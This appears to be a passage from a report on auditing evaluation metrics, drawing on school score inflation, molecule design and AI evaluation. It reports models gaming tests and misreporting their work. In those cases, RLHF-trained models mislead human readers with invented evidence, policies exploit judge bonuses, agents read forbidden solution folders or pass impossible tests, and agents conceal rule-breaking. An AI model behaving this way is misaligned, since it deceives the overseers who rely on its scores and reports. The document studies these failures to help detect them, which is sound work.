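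Cognition tries to guard against this by keeping the tasks private and having each task writer play a lazy or adversarial programmer who tries to pass with a deliberately bad solution. The writer also produces a valid solution that differs from the reference one, to check that the criteria do not reject it. Both exercises would improve any rubric, but they cover only the tricks that the task writers can think of.

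Cognition also trains coding models. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, write that the company has been refining its principles of good software engineering through FrontierCode and now through training as well. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported a score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 for its next model. The newer version of the benchmark gives a rough check on that score:

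| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Kimi K3 is a better comparison than Grok 4.7 for detecting overfitting, because Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further. SWE-2 beat Grok 4.7 on the old version and lost to it on the new one. Its lead over Kimi K3, however, was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new, so the gain from Cognition's training held up on harder tasks. But the same company designed both versions with the same methods, and a flaw common to both would have raised both scores. A more independent test would be to have maintainers read both models' patches without knowing which model wrote each one.

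### Readers who approve wrong answers

Readers make errors, and a system can learn to exploit them. The best-known experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a system against a reward model. Wen and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs.

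The readers then judged whether each output was correct, without knowing whether it was produced before or after the training. Thirty-five people recruited online had three minutes per question and could refer to the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Known answers to the questions and a full set of tests for the programs showed when the readers were wrong.

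| What the training rewarded | Rise in readers' approval | Wrong outputs that readers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Answers: a reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Answers: a reward model of general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which restates these results, reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. An evaluator using these readers' approval as the audit metric would have seen a clear improvement even though correctness had not improved.

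The trained model's invented evidence was more convincing than the original model's, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, usually three to five simple ones, and some wrong programs passed them all. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so carelessness does not explain why their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

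Later work casts doubt on how well these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code after noticing that the trained models in their own reruns gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions. Each answer would look normal alone, so a reader would have to compare a batch of outputs to spot the pattern.

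This probably happened because the model was given only the start of each story during training. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 88.6% of those in the training set as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering, so the full stories may not account for the whole difference. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study. For the programming task, they found that truncation was less severe, and they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect.

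Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that truncation is common in practice and that hiding the story imitates the situation of people who have no time to check a long document.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training makes models misleading, but it does not affect the measurements of the readers. People working under time pressure approved most of the wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound plausible. This is another example of the shared-error problem, because the reward model and the readers favoured the same kind of argument.

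*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from an evaluator, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Ratings can therefore rise along with misleading language, though the experiment did not measure how often a careful reader would notice it.

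### Making readers harder to mislead

The rule of three needs a correction when readers miss things. If they catch a share *c* of bad outputs, a clean sample of *n* gives an upper limit of roughly:

3 ÷ (*n* × *c*)

Wen and colleagues' readers caught 29.8% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward model. If readers with that detection rate found no errors in 50 answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 20%, compared with 6% if they caught every error. Careful readers who caught 90% of errors could set a slightly lower limit, about 17%, after finding none in only 20 answers. When time is short, it is often better to read fewer outputs carefully than to read more of them quickly.

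The simplest improvement is to give readers more time. The correct answers in the story task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can do this work when they have long enough. Three minutes was too little for a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Even before the training, readers got more than 40% of the two-choice questions wrong.

Tools can help with particular weaknesses of reading by hand. A tool that checks whether a quotation appears in the source would have exposed some of the invented evidence, and Chandna and colleagues note that judges in an earlier study had such a tool. When the outputs are programs, a thorough hidden test suite is a better check than the few simple tests a reader has time to write.

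Experts can catch faults that a general reader would miss, such as a patch that works but will be hard to maintain. But their verdicts vary, as METR's human control showed, so an expert review also needs a control.

The evaluator can estimate *c* by mixing in outputs already known to be right or wrong and counting how many of the wrong ones the readers catch. The wrong ones should include errors from the optimised system, because the baseline's errors may be easier to spot. Wen and colleagues' readers caught 53.3% of the original model's wrong answers. An evaluator who used that figure for the trained model would have put the limit for 50 clean answers at about 11% instead of 20%.

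## Working out what a disagreement between the measures means

Exploitation is only one of several reasons a target metric can rise when the audit metric does not. The table lists an observation that would support each explanation.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Exploitation of the target metric | Adding the suspect feature to baseline outputs raises their target scores but not their audit scores |
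| Overfitting to the tuning items | The target metric's own gain shrinks on new items |
| Chance | The gap disappears with more items or another optimisation run |
| A harder audit | A system that nobody tuned on the target metric shows a similar gap |
| A noisier or less sensitive audit | Repeated audits of the same outputs disagree, or the audit misses an improvement already known to be real |
| An audit of something else | The gap comes mainly from topics or criteria that only one of the metrics covers |
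| Disagreement that predates the optimisation | Baseline outputs with equally high target scores also get low audit scores |

More than one explanation can apply at once, and some shortfall is normal after any selection because the highest scores owe something to luck.

Researchers have studied the problem longest in schools. When a test's scores have consequences, teachers may prepare pupils for that test, and scores can rise by more than the pupils' learning justifies. Education researchers call this *score inflation*.

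### An unfamiliar test in one school district

*The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement* (Koretz, Linn and colleagues, 1991) compared scores on a familiar test and an unfamiliar one in a large, poor urban district in the United States, which the researchers left unnamed. Until 1986, the district used a commercial multiple-choice test that they call Test C. It then switched to a similar one, Test B, and published each school's results. In 1990, the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

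The scores below are grade equivalents. The national average in the spring of third grade is 3.7, and each 0.1 represents a month of schooling.

| Year | Test | Was the district using it? | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | Yes | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | Yes, for the first time | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | Yes | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | No | 3.8, or 3.7 on newer norms |

Norms are the national results that the publisher uses to convert raw scores. Test C's original norms were seven years older than Test B's, so Test C's newer norms give a fairer comparison. Under the newer norms, the median school scored about six months lower on Test C than on Test B.

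Pupils scored 3.7 on Test B in 1987, when it was new to the district, and 3.7 on Test C in 1990, after the district had stopped using it. Their knowledge of maths may have changed little between those years, although scores on two different tests are only roughly comparable. The fall in Test C scores since 1986 does not show that pupils had got worse, because preparation for the test had probably inflated the 1986 scores.

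Pupils might have made less effort on a test that did not count. To check, Koretz and colleagues gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. The median scores on the two tests differed by no more than one month or two percentile points in any subject. Low effort should have reduced the scores on the second test, although extra practice could have hidden a small reduction.

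The researchers also wrote a test that covered the same content as Test B but included open-ended questions. Such questions are harder for anyone, so they controlled for difficulty, which SpecBench did not do. They matched the new test's scores to Test B's in two other districts that did not use Test B as a high-stakes test. Even after this adjustment, pupils in the original district scored seven months lower on the new test than on Test B in maths, and three months lower in reading.

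The evidence for inflation in reading was weaker. In 1990, the median school scored about four months lower on Test C than it had in 1986, but its 1990 scores on Tests B and C were about the same. Its reading score on Test B had risen by only one month since 1987, so there was little gain to check against another test.

The maths gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and another five scored slightly higher on Test C. Subtracting the same amount from every school's score would therefore not have corrected the published results.

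### State tests and the national assessment

The most common audit of American state tests is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils and has few consequences for schools. In *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, Jacob (2007) compared NAEP trends with trends on several states' tests and found considerable score inflation. According to *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), the state scores in Jacob's comparison rose by an average of 0.08 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years.

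Jacob examined Texas in detail. Scores on its state test rose so fast in the 1990s that people spoke of a "Texas miracle", as RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* recounts. They rose faster than scores on NAEP, which differs from the state test in ways that might have explained the gap. Some NAEP questions require written answers, and many of its multiple-choice questions require or allow calculators, rulers or protractors. Jacob used results for individual questions to test these explanations. Differences in the skills tested and in question format explained the faster rise on the state test among fourth graders, but not among eighth graders.

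The fourth-grade result does not necessarily rule out a problem with the state test, because teaching that concentrated on the skills and formats in that test would produce the same pattern. Whether this counts as inflation depends on whether the score is supposed to represent mastery of those skills or of mathematics more broadly.

Jacob discusses this distinction in *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next. In 1996, Chicago began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills before moving up a grade. By 2000, maths scores were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than expected from earlier trends. Pupils also took a state test with lower stakes.

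Over the decade, Chicago improved by roughly the same amount on the state and Iowa tests, which suggests real learning. But its state scores were already catching up with those of other districts before the new policy, and in third and sixth grade the trend did not change when the policy began. This suggests that the policy raised only the Iowa scores. Jacob thinks the data cannot show which interpretation is right, because the two tests had followed different trends before the policy and pupils' effort on either might have changed afterwards.

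Jacob therefore looked at which types of question pupils had got better at. The share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points for number concepts and 6.8 for computation, but only 4.3 for problem-solving. More pupils were answering every question, but guessing could explain only a small part of the gain, because pupils also got a larger share of the questions they attempted right. The results suggest that maths teachers concentrated on some topics more than others. Jacob argues that such gains can still be worthwhile, since a child who has learned to add fractions has learned something useful even if another test does not show it.

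Evaluators of AI systems can break down a gain in the same way, even without a second metric. If a coding agent improves only on the kinds of task in its tuning set, the developer can report a real but narrow improvement.

### Pupils' effort and test security

In *The "Teaching to the Test" Family of Fallacies*, Phelps (2017) rejects auditing high-stakes tests with low-stakes ones. He argues that low-stakes scores are much less reliable because pupils have little reason to try.

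Phelps also blames score inflation on lax security rather than high stakes. In the 1980s, a doctor named John Cannell discovered that every state using nationally normed tests reported above-average results. Phelps points out that those tests had no stakes, and that schools often administered them without outside supervision and could reuse the same questions for years. By contrast, he finds no inflation in university admission tests and professional licensing exams, which have high stakes and tight security.

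He also complains that nobody can replicate the 1991 study because it conceals the identities of the district and the tests. He adds that Test B was not a high-stakes test by the profession's usual definition, which requires important, direct consequences.

The objection about effort is strongest when an audit compares two tests taken at the same time. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, agree that effort can bias an audit, but consider it less of a problem when comparing trends. If pupils try equally little on the audit test each year, every year's score falls by a similar amount, and the effect on the trend mostly cancels out. It does not cancel out if effort changes, as it may have in Chicago. The 1990 comparison of Tests B and C did not compare trends, so it relied on the parallel-form check.

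That check also gives some evidence about whether the questions leaked. If teachers had shown pupils the official questions in advance, the pupils should have done worse on a form with different questions, but they did about as well. Leaked questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless both forms leaked.

Phelps also cites research, much of it on university admission tests, to argue that practising test formats does little for scores. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, reply that coaching for the SAT admission test differs from test preparation in schools. They also consider the SAT studies weaker, because coached and uncoached pupils may differ in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully remove. Most studies of score inflation in schools instead compare how the same pupils, or randomly equivalent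 groups, score on two tests.

The cause of inflation matters for choosing a remedy, because better security would stop leaks but wouldn't stop narrow teaching. The cause matters less for deciding whether to trust a score, since an audit with new questions can detect both problems. Phelps lists NAEP among the secure tests that show no inflation, so his argument about security doesn't count against using NAEP as an audit. His complaint about secrecy is fair, but it doesn't apply to Jacob's study of Texas, which used named tests.

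### Audit items inside the main test

A separate audit test is often unavailable. NAEP, for example, covers only three grades and does not run every year. Koretz and Béguin propose *self-monitoring assessments*, which place audit items inside the high-stakes test. Pupils then answer the audit items and the regular items in the same sitting, with the same reason to try.

Which audit items to use depends on the kind of test preparation they are meant to detect. Teachers may spend more time on topics that the test usually includes and less on others. Pupils really improve on the tested topics, but the total score exaggerates their knowledge of the subject. *Content audit items* detect this by covering important topics that the test usually leaves out.

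Teachers may also coach pupils to recognise incidental features of questions. For example, questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers, and one test-preparation book told pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil could then find the third side of a triangle without understanding the theorem. *Style audit items*, such as a calculator question whose answer is not a whole number, test the same content in an unfamiliar way.

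Koretz, Jennings and colleagues tried this approach in New York State's maths tests for three grades, to find out whether audit items could detect score inflation that was already well documented. Over the first three years of the state's eighth-grade test, the average score had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's NAEP score did over a four-year period that included those three years.

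One of the three studies put audit items in a separate trial test, where pupils might not have tried hard. Another put up to four audit items in each form of the real test. The third used questions on topics that the state had just begun to test.

Pupils might have scored lower on the audit items because those items were harder, so a lower score alone would not have proved inflation. The researchers therefore compared the gap between ordinary and audit items across groups of pupils. They focused especially on pupils who had scored just below the "Proficient" mark the year before, since schools had the most to gain from preparing them for the test. A wider gap for these pupils would suggest test preparation, because harder items should affect them about as much as others.

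In many trials, the gap was related to scoring just below the mark or to school poverty, as the researchers expected from earlier research on test preparation. Other trials found no relationship. The small number of audit items made real effects hard to detect, so these null results are weak evidence against the method. But they mean that a school could not yet treat a small gap as proof that its scores were sound.

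For an AI system, the baseline can serve as the comparison group, as the agent without visible tests did in the earlier control for difficulty. The audit items, like hidden tests, would need replacing for each round of tuning.

### Estimating a trend from two tests that disagree

Once an audit has revealed a disagreement, the evaluator still needs an estimate of how much quality improved. The model that reardon and colleagues published in August 2026 combines two tests instead of choosing between them. For each state, it assumes that:

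measured change on a test = true change on that test + error

The true changes in state test and NAEP scores can differ. Scores may rise faster on one test on average, and the two changes may be imperfectly correlated because the tests cover different skills or because score inflation varies between states. The model estimates the average difference and the correlation separately from the error.

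The researchers fitted it to two-year changes in reading and maths scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic period and any period in which a state changed its test. On average, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores every two years.

Much of the remaining disagreement was noise. States use new questions each year and must convert the results to the old scale, and a small mistake in the conversion can shift a whole state's average. When the model ignored this *linking error*, the estimated correlation between true changes on the two tests was 0.58 for the years since 2015. It was between 0.74 and 0.83 when the model made a realistic allowance for the error. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would probably have overestimated how much the tests differ in what they measure.

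The researchers then compared five ways of estimating the true change in a state's NAEP score. The typical errors below come from the model, in standard deviations of pupils' scores:

| Estimate based on | Typical error |
|---|---|
| NAEP's measured change | 0.047 |
| The state test's measured change | 0.087 |
| The state test's change, minus its average excess over NAEP | 0.074 |
| The state test's change, shrunk towards the average | 0.033 |
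| Both tests' changes, shrunk towards the average | 0.027 |

Shrinking an estimate means moving it closer to the average for all states, because an unusually large change is likely to be partly error. Using the reported variances for the years since 2015, the last method works out at about:

estimated NAEP change = −0.018 + 0.33 × (measured NAEP change + 0.018) + 0.18 × (state test change − 0.029)

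The average change in this period was −0.018 on NAEP and +0.029 on state tests. If a state's scores rose by 0.10 on its own test and 0.04 on NAEP, the estimate would be −0.018 + 0.019 + 0.013 = 0.014. The estimate is lower than either measured change because state tests usually rise faster than NAEP and both changes were well above average.

The state test is therefore useful even though its gains are too high on average. Adding it to NAEP reduces the typical error from 0.047 to 0.027. But the model uses NAEP as the standard, and it does not show whether state scores rise faster because of inflation or because those tests fit what schools teach. The average excess of state gains over NAEP gains also changes over time, from 0.009 in one two-year period to 0.086 in another, although few states had usable data in the second.

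A developer who has scored dozens of earlier systems with both a target metric and an audit metric could estimate a similar model, but a single audit does not provide enough data.

### Control classifiers in molecule design

A dispute in drug design shows how easily an evaluator can mistake an existing disagreement between measures for exploitation. In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues studied programs that design molecules to score well on a classifier that predicts whether a molecule will act on a particular protein. In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022), Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated the experiment and offered a different explanation.

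The original researchers split a set of known molecules in half at random and trained three classifiers:

- The *optimisation classifier* learned from the first half. The design programs tried to raise its score.
- The *model control* learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The *data control* learned from the second half.

Each score was the share of the classifier's decision trees that predicted activity. As the programs ran, the optimisation score rose, while the control scores ended up below it and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the programs were exploiting peculiarities of one classifier and its training data. They recommended stopping a run when the control scores stop rising.

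This conclusion depends on the assumption that the three classifiers would have agreed about ordinary molecules with high scores. To test this, Langevin and colleagues held back a tenth of the known molecules from all three classifiers, then added close chemical relatives of these molecules to get more data. For the protein EGFR, the ordinary molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2, even though no design program had generated or modified them.

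The classifiers probably disagreed because they had too few active molecules to learn from. Only 40 of the 842 molecules in the EGFR data were active, which left about 18 for each half after a tenth of the data was held back. Two classifiers can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about which molecules should rank highest.

Langevin and colleagues then calculated what the control scores should have been without exploitation:

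1. They grouped the ordinary molecules by optimisation score.
2. For each designed molecule, they drew control scores at random from ordinary molecules in the same group.
3. They used these draws to find the range that should contain 95% of control scores.
4. They compared the designed molecules' actual control scores with that range.

The actual scores did not fall below the range for any of the three proteins. The existing disagreement could therefore explain the whole gap, although this does not rule out exploitation by the programs.

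The researchers also set up two tasks in which the classifiers largely agreed about ordinary molecules. In one, they divided similar molecules evenly between the two halves. In the other, they changed the classifiers' settings to make them less sensitive to chance patterns in the data. The same design programs now raised all the scores together, with no major gap between them. But the researchers had also started the programs from the held-back molecules instead of molecules picked at random from a large database, so the classifiers' better agreement may not be the only reason the scores rose together.

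Both teams' results imply that the optimisation score was too optimistic, but they suggest different fixes. If the design program is finding unusual molecules that one classifier scores too highly, stopping it earlier may help. If the classifiers cannot identify good molecules even among ordinary ones, the developer needs better data or a better classifier.

Agreement between the classifiers did not guarantee useful molecules either. Even in the two new tasks, one program produced molecules with long sulphur chains and other features that made them poor drug candidates. All three classifiers scored such molecules highly, another case of shared error.

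### Comparing outputs with similar scores

Before attributing a gap between the metrics to exploitation, an evaluator should measure how much they already disagree on unoptimised outputs with similar scores on the target metric. An average over all unoptimised outputs is not enough, because the metrics may disagree more on the high-scoring outputs that optimisation favours.

In this invented example, a judge provides the target metric and a panel provides the audit metric, both on a scale of 0 to 100:

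| Judge's score | Share of baseline outputs | Panel's average, baseline | Share of optimised outputs | Panel's average, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 65 | 70% | 55 | 20% | 54 |
| About 75 | 25% | 60 | 30% | 58 |
| About 85 | 5% | 63 | 50% | 52 |

The judge's average rises from 68.5 to 78.0, a gain of 9.5 points. The panel's average falls from 56.7 to 54.2. To find out how much of this disagreement is new, the evaluator applies the baseline's panel scores to the optimised system's mix of outputs:

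expected panel average = 0.20 × 55 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.50 × 63 = 60.5

If the relationship between the metrics had stayed the same, the panel's average would have risen by only 3.8 points. The usual disagreement therefore explains why the panel's gain would be smaller than the judge's, but not why the panel's average is 6.3 points lower than expected. Most of that shortfall comes from outputs that the judge scored at about 85, so the evaluator should read those first.

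Only 5% of the baseline outputs are in that top group, so the evaluator may need to generate many more baseline outputs to get a reliable average. If the optimised system's scores are higher than any the baseline can produce, there are no baseline outputs to compare with, and the evaluator needs people to rate the optimised system's outputs.

The comparison shows whether optimisation has changed how the metrics relate to each other, but a shortfall of zero would not show that the outputs had improved. In the earlier best-of-n example, average quality collapsed although the relationship between score and quality stayed the same for each output. If the relationship between the metrics hasn't changed but the audit metric still fails to rise, the developer should replace or repair the target metric before optimising further.

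## Testing the audit itself and knowing what it can miss

A clean audit may mean that a gain is real or that the audit could not detect a problem. To test the audit, an evaluator can plant a known flaw and check whether the audit finds it.

### A judge with a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in a judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to raise a score with two parts:

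target score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if an answer contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, blessing phrases, praise for the answer itself and a fixed layout. The researchers did eight training runs, testing each feature on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and the instruction-following set VerInstruct. They recorded the ordinary judge's score separately so they could see when the model started collecting the bonus instead of improving.

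They dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which two signals both passed a threshold: the gap between the two scores, and the share of high-scoring answers that contained the feature. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result. The model exploited the bonus in six runs:

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step | Best detector's estimate |
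|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed layout | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The odds ratio comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. The model generally exploited a feature sooner when the ratio was high, probably because training that reinforced good answers also reinforced the feature. Six runs are few, but the researchers found the same tendency with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

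In the other two runs, the model never learned to exploit the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in those tasks for the model to discover them in time. An evaluator who copies this test should therefore confirm that the system has exploited the planted flaw before drawing any conclusion from a clean audit.

The researchers also tested whether AI agents could find the start of exploitation from the prompts, outputs, target scores and rubrics alone. The best detector, which compared early outputs with late ones, was off by an average of 20 steps, mostly because of the layout run. Two simpler monitors examined each step separately and missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, probably because a single answer ending with a blessing looks harmless. Every run contained exploitation, so the test could not measure how often the detectors would raise a false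 alarm.

Even a perfect record on a few planted flaws is weak evidence that an audit works. An audit that misses 39% of flaws of a certain kind has about a 5% chance of catching six in a row (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because an evaluator can plant only the kinds of flaw someone has thought of.

### Planted shortcuts for agents

For agents, the evaluator can plant a shortcut in the working environment and have software record whether the agent uses it, so nobody has to judge from a transcript whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) did this in 21 text-based games. For example, some had a file containing the answer, and others had a bug in the code that enforced the rules.

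Twelve models used a planted shortcut in an average of 17.2% of attempts, where each attempt was three games in a row. The rate was 34.8% for the bugs and 12.7% for the answer files. GPT-5.4 never opened an answer file but exploited the bugs in 28% of its attempts, so an audit that planted only answer files would have missed its shortcut use.

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the method to 89 coding tasks. They put a folder with the reference solution and the tests in each agent's workspace, then varied what the prompt said about it. The table shows how often two of the five models accessed the files:

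| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid solving the task in an unintended way | 15.9% | 59.8% |
| Do not read this folder | 0.0% | 16.3% |

The researchers call their rates lower bounds because the software monitors only the planted files, so an agent that exploits some other weakness in a task counts as honest.

The rates are lower bounds only if every access to the folder counts as exploitation, which is debatable when the prompt contains no warning. The notice in the folder describes its contents but includes no instruction to stay out. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The second row is better evidence of exploitation, because the prompt included a request to avoid unintended solutions.

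Agents also used the planted files more on harder tasks, so an audit built from easy tasks could underestimate how often a system will exploit shortcuts in real work.

### Impossible cases and null systems

Wahi recommends adding *canary cases* to an evaluation. No honest system can pass these cases, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. For example, the recorded answer to a question could be a random six-digit number, which an honest system would have about one chance in a million of guessing. Such cases would probably have exposed the agents that copied cached answers and passed all 47 of Wahi's contract cases. They would not expose an agent that exploits the judge's high scores for stock phrases, because that agent never sees the recorded answers.

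ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark, uses tests that contradict the written specification, so a program can pass them only by violating the specification. When Roth and colleagues ran four recent models on its impossible tasks, the models exploited 78% to 100% of them. On another benchmark, EvilGenie, the same models exploited at most 2% of tasks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 exploited tasks most often on Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench and least often on ImpossibleBench. A low exploitation rate on one kind of planted test is therefore poor evidence of a low rate on another kind.

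A *null system* gives the same answer to every task. Its score shows how much credit a metric gives for no work, which is not always zero. For example, a compiler that rejected every program would probably pass the roughly one-fifth of SpecBench's hidden compiler tests that use invalid programs.

Some null systems score better than real ones. In Wahi's loop, a constant rating of 3 had a smaller average error than the original judge. Checking its correlation with the experts' ratings would have exposed it, because a constant rating cannot rank one codebase above another. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that specially designed constant answers could win more than 80% of comparisons on benchmarks graded by language models.

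An evaluator can score a simple null system with both the target metric and the audit metric before any tuning. If the null system scores close to the baseline system on either metric, that metric needs repair. A low score is less informative, since an optimiser may find a constant answer that scores much higher than the evaluator's.

### How reuse turns an audit into a target

Developers who use audit scores to choose among versions of a system are tuning on the audit metric. After enough such choices, the audit metric becomes a second target metric.

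If a team audits 10 equally good prompts and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest score will be about 3.1 points too high on average. With 150 equally good prompts, it will be about 5.3 points too high.

Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to reuse hidden items safely, called the *reusable holdout*. Software stands between the developers and the hidden items, and works like this:

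1. The developers submit a system, and the software compares its average score on the tuning items with its average on the hidden items.
2. If the two averages are close, the software reports only the tuning score, which the developers already knew.
3. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software reports the hidden score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the developers need new hidden items.

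The software adds noise to the threshold too. The developers therefore learn little about the hidden items unless they have overfitted. Leaving out a constant and a small logarithmic factor, the number of hidden items needed grows as:

√*B* × ln(*m*/β) ÷ τ²

Here *m* is the number of questions the developers ask and *B* is the budget. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the score the system would get on unlimited new items. If β is 5%, increasing *m* from 100 to 10,000 requires only about 1.6 times as many items. Halving τ requires four times as many items.

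The guarantee assumes that the hidden items are a random sample of the items that matter and that developers learn about them only through the software. It covers only overfitting, not flaws in the metric.

### A bound for sealed audits

Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, studied a system that earns a reward whenever its prediction error falls on a sealed set of items. It loses the same amount whenever the error rises. Over a long run, the intermediate gains and losses cancel, so the total reward depends only on the first and last errors. Each of these can differ from the true error by at most some amount Δ, which gives:

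recorded improvement ≤ true improvement + 2Δ

Δ is the largest difference between the error on the sealed items and the error on unlimited items, for any system that the tuning process could produce. If there are *N* such systems, errors range from 0 to *R*, and the sealed set has *n* randomly chosen items, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ *R*√(ln(2*N*/δ) ÷ 2*n*)

Reusing the audit increases the possible error because it increases *N*, even though the number of rounds does not appear in the formula. If developers make 20 yes-or-no decisions based on the audit, they could end up with any of 2²⁰, or about a million, systems. For an error rate between 0 and 1, a sealed set of 1,000 items and a 95% guarantee, 2Δ is about 0.19, so the recorded improvement could exceed the true one by about 19 percentage points in the worst case. With 10,000 items, the limit falls to about 6 points.

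Exact scores leak more information than yes-or-no decisions. When Mittal and Gupta gave a search process repeated access to exact audit scores, the recorded improvement exceeded the true one by 3.24 units of prediction error, while their estimate of 2Δ was only 1.64. The inequality still holds, but the true Δ was larger than their estimate because the process could reach so many systems.

Four precautions each kept the excess below 1.64: scoring a new random subset each time, reporting only sufficiently large improvements, rounding the scores, and releasing a single score at the end. The last is the simplest for most audits.

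The bound also fails if the audit counts gains but ignores losses. A system could then alternate between a better and a worse version and be credited with a gain each time it returned to the better one. For the same reason, someone adding up quarterly improvements would have to subtract the declines.

"Goodhart-resistant" in the paper's title refers only to improvement on the audit's own measure, so the proof does not cover flaws in that measure.

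### Separate evaluations for tuning, choosing and confirming

A practical alternative is to use different evaluations for different decisions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, they used three layers of evaluation:

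| Evaluation | Decision based on its results |
|---|---|
| Three to five tuning benchmarks | Agents decided which methods to develop further |
| One benchmark hidden from the agents | Researchers chose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an audit that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour | None |

The agents' score was the geometric mean of their improvements on the tuning benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This made it harder for a large gain on one benchmark to offset a failure on another. In a separate comparison, tuning on only one benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

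The best tuning score is too high on average because it is the highest of about 150 noisy scores. The hidden benchmark tested the method with that score more fairly, and the method beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. But the researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further, so the chosen methods' scores on it could also be inflated. They had not used Petri to make either choice, and on Petri the chosen methods beat the original model for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation.

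The evaluation used as a check has to be separate from the target metric in each experiment. When the same researchers had agents improve two larger models using Petri scores directly, Petri became the target metric, so confirming those gains would require another evaluation.

Chen and colleagues also monitored 1,601 of the agents' runs and excluded the 2.4% that contained cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Recording only the first score for each method would prevent this. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark or concealed that they had broken a rule.

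### What a clean audit leaves open

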